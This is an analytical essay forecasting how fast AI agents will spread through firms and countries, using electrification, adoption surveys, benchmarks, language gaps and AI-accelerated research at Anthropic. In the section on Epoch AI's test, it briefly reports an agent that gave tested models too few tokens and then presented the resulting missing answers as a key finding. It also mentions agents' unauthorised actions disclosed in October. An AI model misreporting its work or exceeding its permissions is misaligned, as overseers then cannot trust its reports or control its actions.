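The real gain came from giving each machine its own small motor. According to *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, factories no longer had to support heavy shafts, so they could be light, single-storey buildings with machines arranged in the order the product moved through them. Workers could now start and stop their own machines, so they needed more training and different contracts.

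Owners had good reason to wait, because their old factories still made money and the new layout worked best in a new building. They switched when power became cheap and a building boom began, just as the old equipment was wearing out. Manufacturing productivity then grew about five percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the decade before, and David linked roughly half of that acceleration to the growth in electric motors.

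Giving an accountant an AI agent and changing nothing else is a bit like replacing a factory's steam engine with one large electric motor, but it could save more. Power was only a few percent of a factory's costs, so cheaper power alone could not save much. Wages are most of an accountancy practice's costs, so an agent that did an hour of skilled work for $20 would save the practice money even if the office otherwise ran as before.

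### Why the benefits show up late in the statistics

Rebuilding also costs money before it earns any, and official statistics mostly leave out this investment. Suppose a practice of 20 people bills clients $4 million a year. Two of them spend a year writing down procedures and tidying client files so that an AI agent can use them. Billing falls to $3.6 million that year on the same payroll, so measured productivity falls by 10%, although the practice has built something valuable. Later the same 20 people bill $5 million, and measured productivity jumps, partly because nobody recorded the earlier work as an investment.

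In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson named this pattern after its shape, a dip followed by a rise. They estimated the hidden investment that went with research, software and computer hardware. Including it put American productivity 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. AI's effect on these figures was still small in 2018 but growing.

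If they are right, small measured gains are weak evidence against AI. They are not evidence for it either, because a firm that wasted a year on a useless AI project would show the same dip.

### What an office has to rebuild

Much of the rebuilding in an office concerns what staff know. Some of what they know is tacit, meaning that they use it but haven't written it down. A partner may know that a client's "consulting fees" are payments to a brother-in-law. The agent won't find that in the files, and the partner may not think to mention it.

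Getting access to data takes time too. A practice keeps records in payroll software, bank portals and years of email, each with its own permissions, and some clients may have agreed to let only named staff see their records. After the unauthorised actions that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in October, a careful firm has good reason to grant an agent access slowly.

Until agents are reliable enough to work alone, somebody also has to check what they produce. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round of Epoch AI's test of models on its staff's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or returned all of their work if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing such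 a small token budget that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models. A reviewer has to know the subject well to catch a mistake like that, so a firm that uses such an agent can't easily do without its experts.

### The argument that change will take decades

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy about as slowly as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and people using those products. Progress in the laboratory can speed up invention without doing much to speed up the other two. In a set of slides with the same title, Narayanan says the transformation will come "over decades."

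Their strongest evidence comes from decisions that can seriously harm people. They listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques, even though far more powerful ones were available. Prospect mentions another of their examples, hospital software that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested one widely used sepsis model in 2021, it missed about two thirds of the patients who developed the condition.

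Some hospitals adopted the sepsis product too early, so that example is better evidence of the need for caution than of slow adoption. IDx-DR, an AI test for diabetic eye disease, is a clearer case. Kevin Wu and colleagues at Stanford searched a large database of American insurance claims and found only about 15,000 for AI eye tests of this kind by mid-2023, five years after regulators approved the first one. The database does not cover everyone, but 15,000 claims is few for a country where about 38 million people have diabetes.

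One objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI will diffuse slowly was that hundreds of millions of people started using chatbots almost at once. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they reply that people can get a tool instantly and still take years to integrate it into their work. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* separates their claim about jobs, which depends on slow diffusion, from their claim that society can withstand misuse of AI, so a reader can accept the claim about jobs without accepting the other. They still base the claim about jobs on the need to build products, change workflows and deal with regulation.

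Critics object to the word "normal" as much as to the timetable. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that benchmarks exaggerate usefulness and that organisations change slowly, but argues that the essay uses these points to play down the size of AI's eventual effect. *Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer?* discusses an interview in which Narayanan imagined chief executives leaving most big decisions to AI, and asks how a machine that could do this would be normal. The question has some force, because AI that could make those decisions could presumably also help to plan its own introduction, unlike an electric motor.

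### Hiring AI like a remote worker

The opposing argument is that firms could take on AGI much as they already take on new employees. American employers hire about five million people a month without redesigning the office for each one. A new remote worker gets an account, reads the files and asks colleagues questions. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a "drop-in remote worker" that would join a firm in the same way.

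Aschenbrenner thought adoption could be sudden, because weaker AI takes a lot of work to integrate and firms may put off that work until a model can do it for them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel went further in December 2025, arguing that AI with human abilities would spread faster than human workers do. It could read a company's messages and documents within minutes, and every copy could share what one copy had learned. Employers would also take less risk than when hiring a person, because they would know from other firms how the same model performs. On this view, if AI spreads slowly, it is probably because it still lacks important abilities.

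New firms could also replace slow ones. A new professional firm run by AI agents would have no old software to connect and no partners to persuade, just as a new factory in the 1920s had no drive shafts to tear out. If it charged a third of the usual fee, established firms would have to change or lose clients.

How well AI agents work in organisations depends on whether they can learn on the job. Storing long-term memories was one of the weakest abilities of the 2025 models, and an agent that has to rely on rereading written records would never pick up an office's unwritten rules. New firms also start small, and those in their first year employ only about 2% of American private-sector workers. An AI-run firm could grow much faster than its headcount would suggest, but in accountancy and law it would still need a licensed person to sign some of the work.

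Narayanan and Kapoor expect shallow use in 2026 because firms change slowly, while Patel expects it because AI is not yet good enough to hire. Jobs that AI already does well are therefore a better test of the two arguments. Epoch AI dropped basic chart drawing from its test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step. *OpenAI's Agents Now Accelerate the Lab's Own Research* (Linford, 2026) reports that coding agents at OpenAI log 3.1 workdays for every human workday. These examples support the remote-worker argument for software and data work, where mistakes are usually easy to fix. But both organisations specialise in AI and are very different from a hospital or a family-owned builder.

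### How fast firms are taking up AI

The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of American firms used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. TechInformed, citing a paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, puts the figure at just over 21% for the second quarter. A rise from 18% to 21% in about five months gives a growth constant of roughly 0.46, though an error of half a percentage point in either survey would change it by about 0.08.

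Longer series give slightly higher rates. Under the Census Bureau's older question, the share of firms using AI rose by 68% in the year to September 2025, a growth constant of a little over 0.5. This series can't be joined to the newer one because in November 2025 the bureau widened its question from using AI to produce goods and services to using it in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, reports that the share among firms with at least ten employees rose from 8% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, a growth constant of 0.53.

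AI is spreading through firms at about the rate needed for 2030–2040, and faster than smartphones spread among people. If the rate stays at 0.46 a year, nine in ten American firms will use some AI by about the start of 2034. Small firms may delay this. In August 2026, about a fifth of the smallest firms used AI, compared with more than a third of the largest, according to *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*.

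Firms' plans have become a decent predictor of their AI use six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, slightly more than 20% expected to be using AI six months later, and just over 21% were.

These surveys count a firm as using AI even if it did so only once in two weeks, to write an advertisement. The share of working hours in which people use generative AI is a better measure of depth. It rose from 4.1% in November 2024 to 5.7% in August 2025, which is also a growth constant of 0.46. If that continues, workers will use generative AI in half of their hours by late 2031. This measure covers only workers' own use of AI, so it leaves out work done by unsupervised agents.

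### What AI has done for productivity so far

Researchers have found clear productivity gains from AI in some jobs. In a study of about 5,000 customer-support workers, an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by about 15%, and beginners improved the most.

Across whole workforces, the measured effects are much smaller. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers in jobs that suit chatbots. They found that users saved about 3% of their time, but found no effect on pay or hours worked. In February 2026, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues published a survey of almost 6,000 executives in four countries. More than 80% reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity over three years.

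Self-reported time savings are also unreliable. In an experiment by METR in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. These results mostly concern chatbots and early coding tools, so they are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, but they do show that a tool can reach most large firms years before it has much effect on output.

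### Success on real freelance projects

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests whether AI agents can do paid work from start to finish. 358 freelancers supplied its 240 projects from work they had done through Upwork, including architectural drawings, animations, data analysis and web apps. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the average price was $633. Three evaluators compare each result with the freelancer's own work and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it.

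When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 passed 15.8% by July 2026. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, about twice the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026).

The odds of success therefore grew about seven times as fast as the odds that a firm uses AI. If the odds of success keep growing at that rate, the best agent will succeed on 90% of the projects in the second half of 2027 and on 99% by mid-2028. These dates are far earlier than the MIT data on text-based work suggested, which is a good reason to suspect that dates in the late 2030s are too pessimistic.

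The extrapolation is crude, though. Some of the early gain came from better conditions. The first agents could spend $30 per project, while Fable 5 could spend $150, and by July the testers had added a second agent to criticise the work before submission. The remaining projects, such as transcribing music or playing a game to test it, may be harder for AI in ways that extra computing does not fix. None of the projects involves talking to a client. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) concludes that tasks like these are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can take over a profession.

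Failed attempts raise the cost of each success. If an agent spends $150 on every project and succeeds on 15.8% of them, each success costs about $950, more than the average freelancer charges. At a 41.3% success rate, each costs about $363. The client also has to work out which results are good, and an AI judge is not yet much help. The Center for AI Safety built one that opened and inspected the files as a client would. It passed GPT-5.5's work on 17.9% of the projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. One of GPT-5.5's submissions included an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was a crude block.

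Freelance clients have started to change what they ask for. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets, take more hours and combine skills in new ways. So far, some clients are spending what they save with AI on bigger projects.

### A tutor that students seldom used

A tool can go unused even when it is free, approved and already on the screen. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Students who were behind in mathematics already had a daily remedial session. The researchers randomly chose some of them to spend it on Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, with an AI tutor, Khanmigo, that coaches students without giving away the answers.

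*One Click Away* reported a gain of about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, much the same as other studies have found for Khan Academy without AI. Nearly all the students tried the tutor at least once, but LA School Report quotes the researchers as saying that "engagement was thin". The same article describes another AI tutoring programme, in which students were supposed to do an hour a week but averaged about two minutes in one district and five in another.

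In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, who founded the organisation, instead prefers the gain of 0.14 standard deviations that the trial implies for a full year of active participation. That is a fair estimate of what the lessons can do for a student who uses them. A school that buys the software should expect the smaller gain, because buying it doesn't ensure that students participate. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that a keen student could use the technology as a good tutor, but "most students don't use it that way."

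A tutor is harder to spread than an accounting agent because it works only if the student makes an effort, while the agent is meant to remove effort. The trial is still a fair warning about the many office tools that busy people must remember to use, but it is a weaker guide to agents that receive their work automatically, such as one that gets every incoming invoice.

### When most firms could rely on unsupervised agents

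Firms have barely begun to use AI agents without checking their work, so estimating when this use will spread requires a growth rate taken from something else. The table shows when half of firms, and then nine tenths, would use agents this way if a tenth did so by the start of 2030 or 2035.

| Growth constant | Half, from 10% in 2030 | 90%, from 10% in 2030 | Half, from 10% in 2035 | 90%, from 10% in 2035 |
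|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (electric motors) | 2045 | 2059 | 2050 | 2064 |
| 0.33 (smartphones) | 2037 | 2043 | 2042 | 2048 |
| 0.45 (AI in firms now) | 2035 | 2040 | 2040 | 2045 |
| 0.9 (twice the current rate) | 2032 | 2035 | 2037 | 2040 |

Software work probably belongs in one of the bottom two rows, with an early start, because agents should be reliable enough soon and programmers already use them heavily. In ordinary office work, agents could spread at the current rate, or somewhat faster if they learn a firm's systems themselves, but the starting date is less certain. If reliability comes as late as the MIT data suggest and the first tenth of firms don't rely on unsupervised agents until 2037, only about 30% will do so in 2040. If progress on freelance projects is the better guide, the first tenth could do so by 2030. Medicine and other dangerous work look closest to the top row,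 where agents reach half of users only in 2045 even with an early start. These dates are for countries that already have the money and connections, and poorer ones would probably start later.

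## Reaching people and firms in every country

Poorer countries would start later because fewer of their people are online, models make more mistakes in many of their languages, and foreign companies own the best models. Even so, an AGI first sold in 2030 would probably be available in most countries (level 1) within a year or two. Firms in poorer countries would probably come to rely on unsupervised agents (level 2) three to seven years after firms in leading countries, so many would still be checking the AI's work in 2040. In the poorest countries, people would still do most of the work.

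"Worldwide" can refer to countries, people or money, and the choice matters most for level 3. High-income countries have about a sixth of the world's people but produce around 60% of its output at market prices, so AI could do much of the world's work by value while most people never used it. If we count people instead, mobile phones are a reasonable standard. Phones are clearly in use worldwide, although the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 16% of people aged ten and over don't own one (ITU, 2026).

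### People without internet or electricity

About 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world, use the internet in 2026, up from 74% a year earlier. Two billion people are still offline. In high-income countries 93% of people are online, compared with 32% in low-income countries. In the previous edition of the same statistics, the figure for low-income countries was 23% (Odendaal, 2026, *Global number of Internet users increases, but the digital divide remains*). Much of the difference between 23% and 32% is probably due to revision, since ITU updates its past estimates every year.

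The share of people online in high-income countries seems to have levelled off at around 93%, so that is a realistic target for the world. At two percentage points a year, the world reaches it in about 2035. If growth slows near the top, as it does on an adoption curve, the date is closer to 2040. Only about two thirds of people in low-income countries would then be online, assuming that their odds of being online grow as fast as the world's.

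At least seven in eight people who are offline have mobile coverage but lack a phone, the money or the skills to get online. About 97% of the world's population lives within reach of at least a 3G network, which leaves about 250 million people without coverage. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1% of average income per person, three times the usual affordability target.

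A $20 monthly AI subscription costs $240 a year, more than a fifth of average income in any country the World Bank classes as low-income. Developers can charge less in poorer countries. In 2025, for example, OpenAI launched a plan in India for 399 rupees a month, under $5.

Electricity is spreading more slowly than the internet. ESMAP's *Access to Electricity*, a chapter of the 2026 progress report by the World Bank and other agencies, reports that 655 million people lacked it in 2024, 563 million of them in sub-Saharan Africa. The share of people with access rose by 0.35 points a year from 2020 to 2024. At that pace, everybody would have electricity in about 2047, but the latest figures are worse. The number without power fell by only 11.5 million in 2024, and ESMAP expects access to rise only from 91.9% to 92.5% by 2030.

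Population growth explains much of this. According to SEforALL's *Universal Electricity Access by 2030*, Africa has connected 453 million people since 2010 while its population grew by 443 million. The Mission 300 programme had connected another 50 million Africans by June 2026 and aims for 300 million by 2030, which would improve the trend considerably. But World Bank (2026) reports that international finance for clean energy in the least developed countries fell by 11% in 2024, and that many households near a power line cannot afford the connection fee.

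"Access" is also a low standard, since it can mean a small solar kit that runs a few lights and charges a phone. That is enough for level 1, where the model runs in a data centre and the user needs only a phone. It is far too little for level 3, because the kit could not charge a robot.

### Who uses AI now

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which takes anonymised data on Microsoft's products and scales them up to allow for phones, other operating systems and people without internet. The method covers 147 economies. Our World in Data warns in *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) that the estimates are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China.

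In the second quarter of 2026, 18.8% of the world's working-age people used AI, according to a Microsoft report covered in 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). That is about a billion people. Stanford HAI estimates that generative AI has reached 53% of the population. Worldwide, that would be more than four billion people, so the estimate probably covers only countries with good surveys.

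In the richer countries that Microsoft groups as the Global North, 28.8% of working-age people used AI, compared with 16.2% in the Global South. Differences within each group are large. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put the United Arab Emirates at 70.1% and the United States, in 21st place, at 31.3%. South Africa was 46th at 23.1%, according to IT-Online, and Thailand was at 12.4%, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

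In percentage points, AI use is growing more than twice as fast in the North as in the South, as Microsoft says, and the gap has widened from 9.8 points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 now. But relative growth has been almost the same, since the share of people using AI in the South was 57% of the North's then and is 56% now. If the South is following the North's adoption curve, it is two to three years behind. At current rates, half of working-age people would use AI by late 2029 in the North and late 2033 in the South.

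Connectivity explains roughly half of the gap in AI use between North and South. In the first quarter, 15.4% of people in the South used AI and 65.7% were online, so just under a quarter of internet users used AI. If internet access in the South matched the North's 90.1% and the same proportion of internet users used AI, 21% of people in the South would use it, closing 5.7 points of the 12.1-point gap. Skills, language, income and the kind of work people do would have to explain the rest. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) counts nearly four billion people who lack the basics needed to use AI, twice as many as are offline.

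Anthropic's Economic Index measures how much people use one product, Claude. It divides a country's share of Claude conversations by its share of the world's working-age population, so a country with average use scores 1. Because the index counts conversations rather than users, one programmer can count for more than a hundred occasional users.

| Country | Share of people using AI (Microsoft, early 2026) | Claude use relative to population (Anthropic, August 2025) |
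|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 63.4% | 4.6 |
| New Zealand | 43.0% | 4.1 |
| Australia | 39.5% | 4.1 |
| Israel | 38.1% | 7.0 |
| United States | 31.3% | 3.6 |

India scored 0.27 and Nigeria about 0.2, so an average Israeli had about 35 times as many conversations with Claude as an average Nigerian. That gap is partly because many of Anthropic's customers write software. Still, countries clearly differ much more in how much people use AI than in whether they use it at all.

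### Technologies arrive sooner, but poor countries use them less

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) found the same pattern in 15 older technologies across 166 countries over nearly two centuries. On average, a technology reached a country 45 years after its invention, and the newer ones arrived sooner.

Comin and Martí Mestieri then separated when a technology arrives from how intensively it is used in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018). They assumed that a technology's use over time follows a curve with the same basic shape in every country. Later arrival moves the curve to the right, and less intensive use moves it down. Because the curve bends, they could estimate the two effects separately. The average lag in arrival fell from roughly 120 years for steam and motor ships to about 50 for the telephone, 15 for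 mobile phones and 7 for the internet. Poor countries caught up with rich ones on this measure, but the gap in intensity of use grew over the same two centuries.

AGI would probably spread much faster than the internet did, because it would run on phones and networks that already exist. At the internet's pace, AGI first sold in 2030 would reach the average country in about 2037. But ChatGPT was available in most countries within months of its release in November 2022. Level 1 therefore needs only a year or two after the first sale, unless a government intervenes.

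The bigger problem is how much people use AI. Anthropic found that when income per person is 1% higher, Claude use per person is about 0.7% higher. At that rate, a country with a tenth of another's income per person uses Claude a fifth as much per person, and a country with a fiftieth uses it 6% as much. If AGI follows the same pattern, it could be on sale everywhere in 2031 and still do little of the work in poor countries in 2040.

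For level 2, we can add a country's delay to the dates for firms in the leading countries. The table shows the share of firms that would rely on unsupervised agents at the start of 2040 if AI kept spreading through firms at its current rate, a growth constant of 0.45.

| Delay behind the leading countries | If a tenth of leading firms do so by 2030 | If a tenth do so by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 51% |
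| 3 years, like the Global South's AI use now | 72% | 21% |
| 7 years, like the internet | 30% | 4% |

These figures are probably too high for the poorest countries, since the curve assumes every firm eventually adopts. Nearly nine in ten workers in low-income countries have informal jobs, and a market stall that keeps no accounts has no use for a bookkeeping agent.

Poor countries sometimes use a technology more than rich ones. About 40% of adults in sub-Saharan Africa had a mobile money account in 2024, the highest share of any region, largely because few people already had bank accounts. Anthropic also found that users in countries with low Claude use were more likely to hand over whole tasks, even after allowing for differences in the tasks. This suggests that people in poorer countries are not especially reluctant to delegate to AI, though early users are unusual and the pattern may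 change as more people join.

### Mistakes in languages other than English

An agent that is reliable in English may be much less reliable in another language. OpenAI tests its models on professional translations of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. In 2024 GPT-4o got about 89% right in English, 78% in Swahili and 62% in Yoruba, which tens of millions of Nigerians speak. A later model, o1, got about 92% in English, 85% in Swahili and 75% in Yoruba. GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached about 88% in Swahili and 81% in Yoruba.

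The gap is closing, though more slowly than it seems. The difference between English and Yoruba scores fell from 27 points with GPT-4o to 17 with o1, but both models made more than three times as many mistakes in Yoruba as in English. English scores also have little room to rise, because around 6% of the original exam's questions contain errors. GPT-4 had already scored 86% in English in March 2023, so Yoruba scores were still more than two years behind English when GPT-5 came out.

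AI models now perform almost as well in better-resourced languages as in English. Microsoft found that the gap between English and Japanese scores on the MMLU exam was 20 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 9 for GPT-4o. On a harder version of the exam, GPT-5's scores in the two languages were within two points of each other. AI use rose by 34% in Japan and 43% in South Korea between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, and Microsoft thinks better language support helped. That is plausible, but new features such as image generation arrived in the same period, and Japan also introduced policies to promote AI.

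If a two-year lag persists, agents that reach 99% reliability on English office work in the late 2030s would reach it in Yoruba around 2040 or later. The lag matters less to many firms than to a farmer who wants advice by phone, because a Nigerian company usually keeps its accounts in English and a Senegalese one in French. The exam covers only 14 languages besides English, out of about 7,000, and doesn't test speech or local tax law.

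### An AI tutor in Sierra Leone

Only 39% of people in Sierra Leone have electricity, yet an AI tutor raised mathematics scores in its schools. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (June 2026) reports a randomised trial in which teachers led lessons using Google's Gemini tutor. After eight weeks, scores were 0.26 standard deviations higher, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Google DeepMind describes this gain as more than a year of typical progress.

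The gain was more than three times the gain in the Tennessee schools, where students had a similar tool for much longer but seldom used it. The teachers in Sierra Leone probably made much of the difference by giving the tutor a fixed place in the lesson. Their students may also have had less help from other sources. The trial is good evidence that AI can be useful in a very poor country long before everybody there is connected.

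The study is weaker evidence that students would benefit equally, since stronger students gained most. It also doesn't test the language problem, because Sierra Leone's schools teach in English. The tutor worked under a teacher's supervision (level 1). Eight weeks is too short to show whether a school system could keep devices charged and teachers trained for years, as a national programme would require.

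### Who may use the best models

Most countries would rely on computers abroad. Researchers at Oxford University found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. Distance hardly matters, since a delay of a fifth of a second makes no difference to an agent closing a month's accounts. But the country hosting the model may cut off access.

Nolan (2026), in *Microsoft's Brad Smith on U.S. AI policy*, reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide, citing a cybersecurity risk. Weeks later, officials pressed OpenAI to limit early access to GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. Fable 5 returned within a month, and GPT-5.6 went on general sale in July. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thinks foreigners misread the withdrawal order, because the government wanted to take the model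 away from everyone, including Americans.

For a foreign customer the effect is the same. An accountancy firm in Lima that had let its staff go and relied on one of those models would have had nobody to do the work for weeks. The order led politicians in Europe and Canada to call for AI that their own countries control. Developers can also withhold models, as Anthropic is now doing. This need not delay level 1 for long, but it gives firms abroad good reason to keep staff or a second supplier ready, which makes level 2 more expensive.

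Open-weight models reduce the risk. Their developers publish the trained model, so anyone with suitable computers can run it and nobody can switch it off. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Even a one-year lag would be small compared with the other delays in poor countries. Users can also keep an open model unchanged for as long as they want, so its test results still apply after the company retires it.

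The largest open models can run only where there is a server with at least eight top-end chips. Those chips cost several hundred thousand dollars in total, which a ministry or bank could afford but a village clinic could not. By the middle estimate used earlier for the world's chips, eight H100s could run about 38 AI workers at once, or about ten if every task needs four agents.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. In January 2025 it published a rule that would have limited sales to most other countries, then dropped it that May before it took effect. A similar rule in the 2030s would do more harm to countries that want their own AI than to those willing to rent it. The supply of open models is also uncertain. Most of the best ones are Chinese, and their developers could stop publishing them once they become valuable enough or their government objects.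 A country could keep using the models it already had, but those models would fall further behind the newest ones each year.

### Cheap labour and scarce professionals

AI replaces workers more slowly where wages are low. Suppose a bookkeeper earns $300 a month, or about $1.90 an hour. In the middle case, three attempts and an AI checker cost $20 for each hour of human work, so the employer wouldn't save money by switching. If that price halves every year, AI agents become cheaper than the bookkeeper after about three and a half years. If it falls thirteenfold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured for a fixed level of performance, they become cheaper in less than a year.

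Low wages also make it cheap to keep a person checking the AI's work. A reviewer who spends an hour on each eight-hour task adds $6.25 to the cost of each hour of AI work if paid $50 an hour, but only 24 cents if paid the bookkeeper's wage. An employer in a low-wage country therefore saves little by removing the reviewer and may stay at level 1 long after agents are reliable enough for level 2.

Physical work is even harder to automate at a profit. More than half of workers in low-income countries are in farming, and a farm labourer who earns $5 for an eight-hour day costs 63 cents an hour. The robot priced earlier costs $3.75 for each hour of human work it replaces, so robots would have to become about six times cheaper or faster before employers there had a reason to buy them.

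The opposite is true where there is no worker to replace. Africa has about 3 doctors for every 10,000 people, and Europe has more than ten times as many. For someone who would otherwise see no doctor, an AI system doesn't have to match a good doctor to be worth using, as with the eye test for diabetes. The same is true of lawyers and engineers where they are scarce.

The best evidence so far comes from clinics that do have staff. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reported on nearly 40,000 patient visits. Clinicians who had an AI assistant checking their decisions made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The study did not find a significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. The clinicians could ignore the AI's advice, so the results don't show how safe it would be on its own.

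Some countries may decide they don't need AGI for this. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends that developing economies adapt "small AI", meaning cheap systems for particular tasks in local languages. A tool that recognises crop diseases on an old phone could help millions of farmers by 2030. Such tools would also reduce demand for a general system, so poor countries could benefit a great deal from AI and still reach only level 1 in 2040.

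## How far AI can speed up its own deployment

Most of the dates so far assume that improving, testing and installing AI will take about as long as it does now. Those who expect wide use well before 2040 think this is the main mistake in cautious forecasts. They argue that once AI can do a skilled engineer's work, it can also do the research that makes the next model more reliable, write the test cases, connect an agent to a firm's payroll software and draft the application to the regulator. A practice that now needs a year to get its files ready for an agent might then need a few weeks. This is a good argument for every step that consists of thinking or coding, but the total time saved depends on how long the other steps take.

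### The arithmetic of a partial speed-up

If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole programme speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The work that AI can't speed up limits how much faster a whole programme can go. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors do little for a computer program if much of it has to run one step at a time. If AI makes 60% of the work in a ten-year programme ten times faster, those six years shrink to 0.6, but the other four stay the same, so the programme takes 4.6 years. Speeding up that 60% even more can't bring the total below four years.

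| Share of a ten-year programme that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | 10 times | 100 times | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.0 years | 4.6 years | 4.1 years | 4 years |
| 80% | 6.0 years | 2.8 years | 2.1 years | 2 years |
| 95% | 5.3 years | 1.5 years | 0.6 years | 0.5 years |

In the first row, raising the speedup s from 10 to 100 saves about half a year. Increasing f, the share of the work that AI can speed up, by another fifth of the total saves 1.8 years, so f usually matters more than s. The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another. If a utility builds a power line while engineers improve the model, the completion date depends only on the slower of the two.

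The steps to wide use differ mainly in what makes them slow:

| What makes the step slow | Examples | What AI can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking and coding | Research, test cases, connecting an agent to a firm's records | Do the work |
| Physical construction | Chip factories, power lines, robots | Design and plan, and later operate the machines |
| Waiting for outcomes | Cancer trials, tax audits, insurance claims | Analyse results sooner, but not make them arrive sooner |
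| Human consent | Regulators, insurers, clients, voters | Prepare the evidence that people decide on |

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on the first row comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside the company for eleven weeks, ending on 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

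The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were.

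METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause it. If the 80% guess is right, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic made heavy redactions. METR reports that these were meant to avoid helping rival developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration will last. METR took no payment, but it disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that criticising redactions could lose it access in future.

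Anthropic's own estimate was similar. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said publicly in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. The private version of that report gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The agreement supports the arithmetic more than the underlying data, which came from Anthropic in both cases.

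### Eight times the code, twice the progress

AI has sped up single steps of work far more than the work as a whole. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. On an internal test of speeding up training code, a May 2025 model made the code run about three times as fast and an April 2026 model made it run 52 times as fast, according to Tom's Hardware. In a METR (2026) survey on the use of AI tools, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

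Large gains in one step are what a doubling overall requires. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that eight times as much code, if it were as good as the old code, would make a researcher more than twice as productive under every standard economic model he tried. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate:

1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more training computation. AI has sped up only the algorithms, so these must be improving two to three times as fast as before.
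2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour must have become four to nine times as productive.
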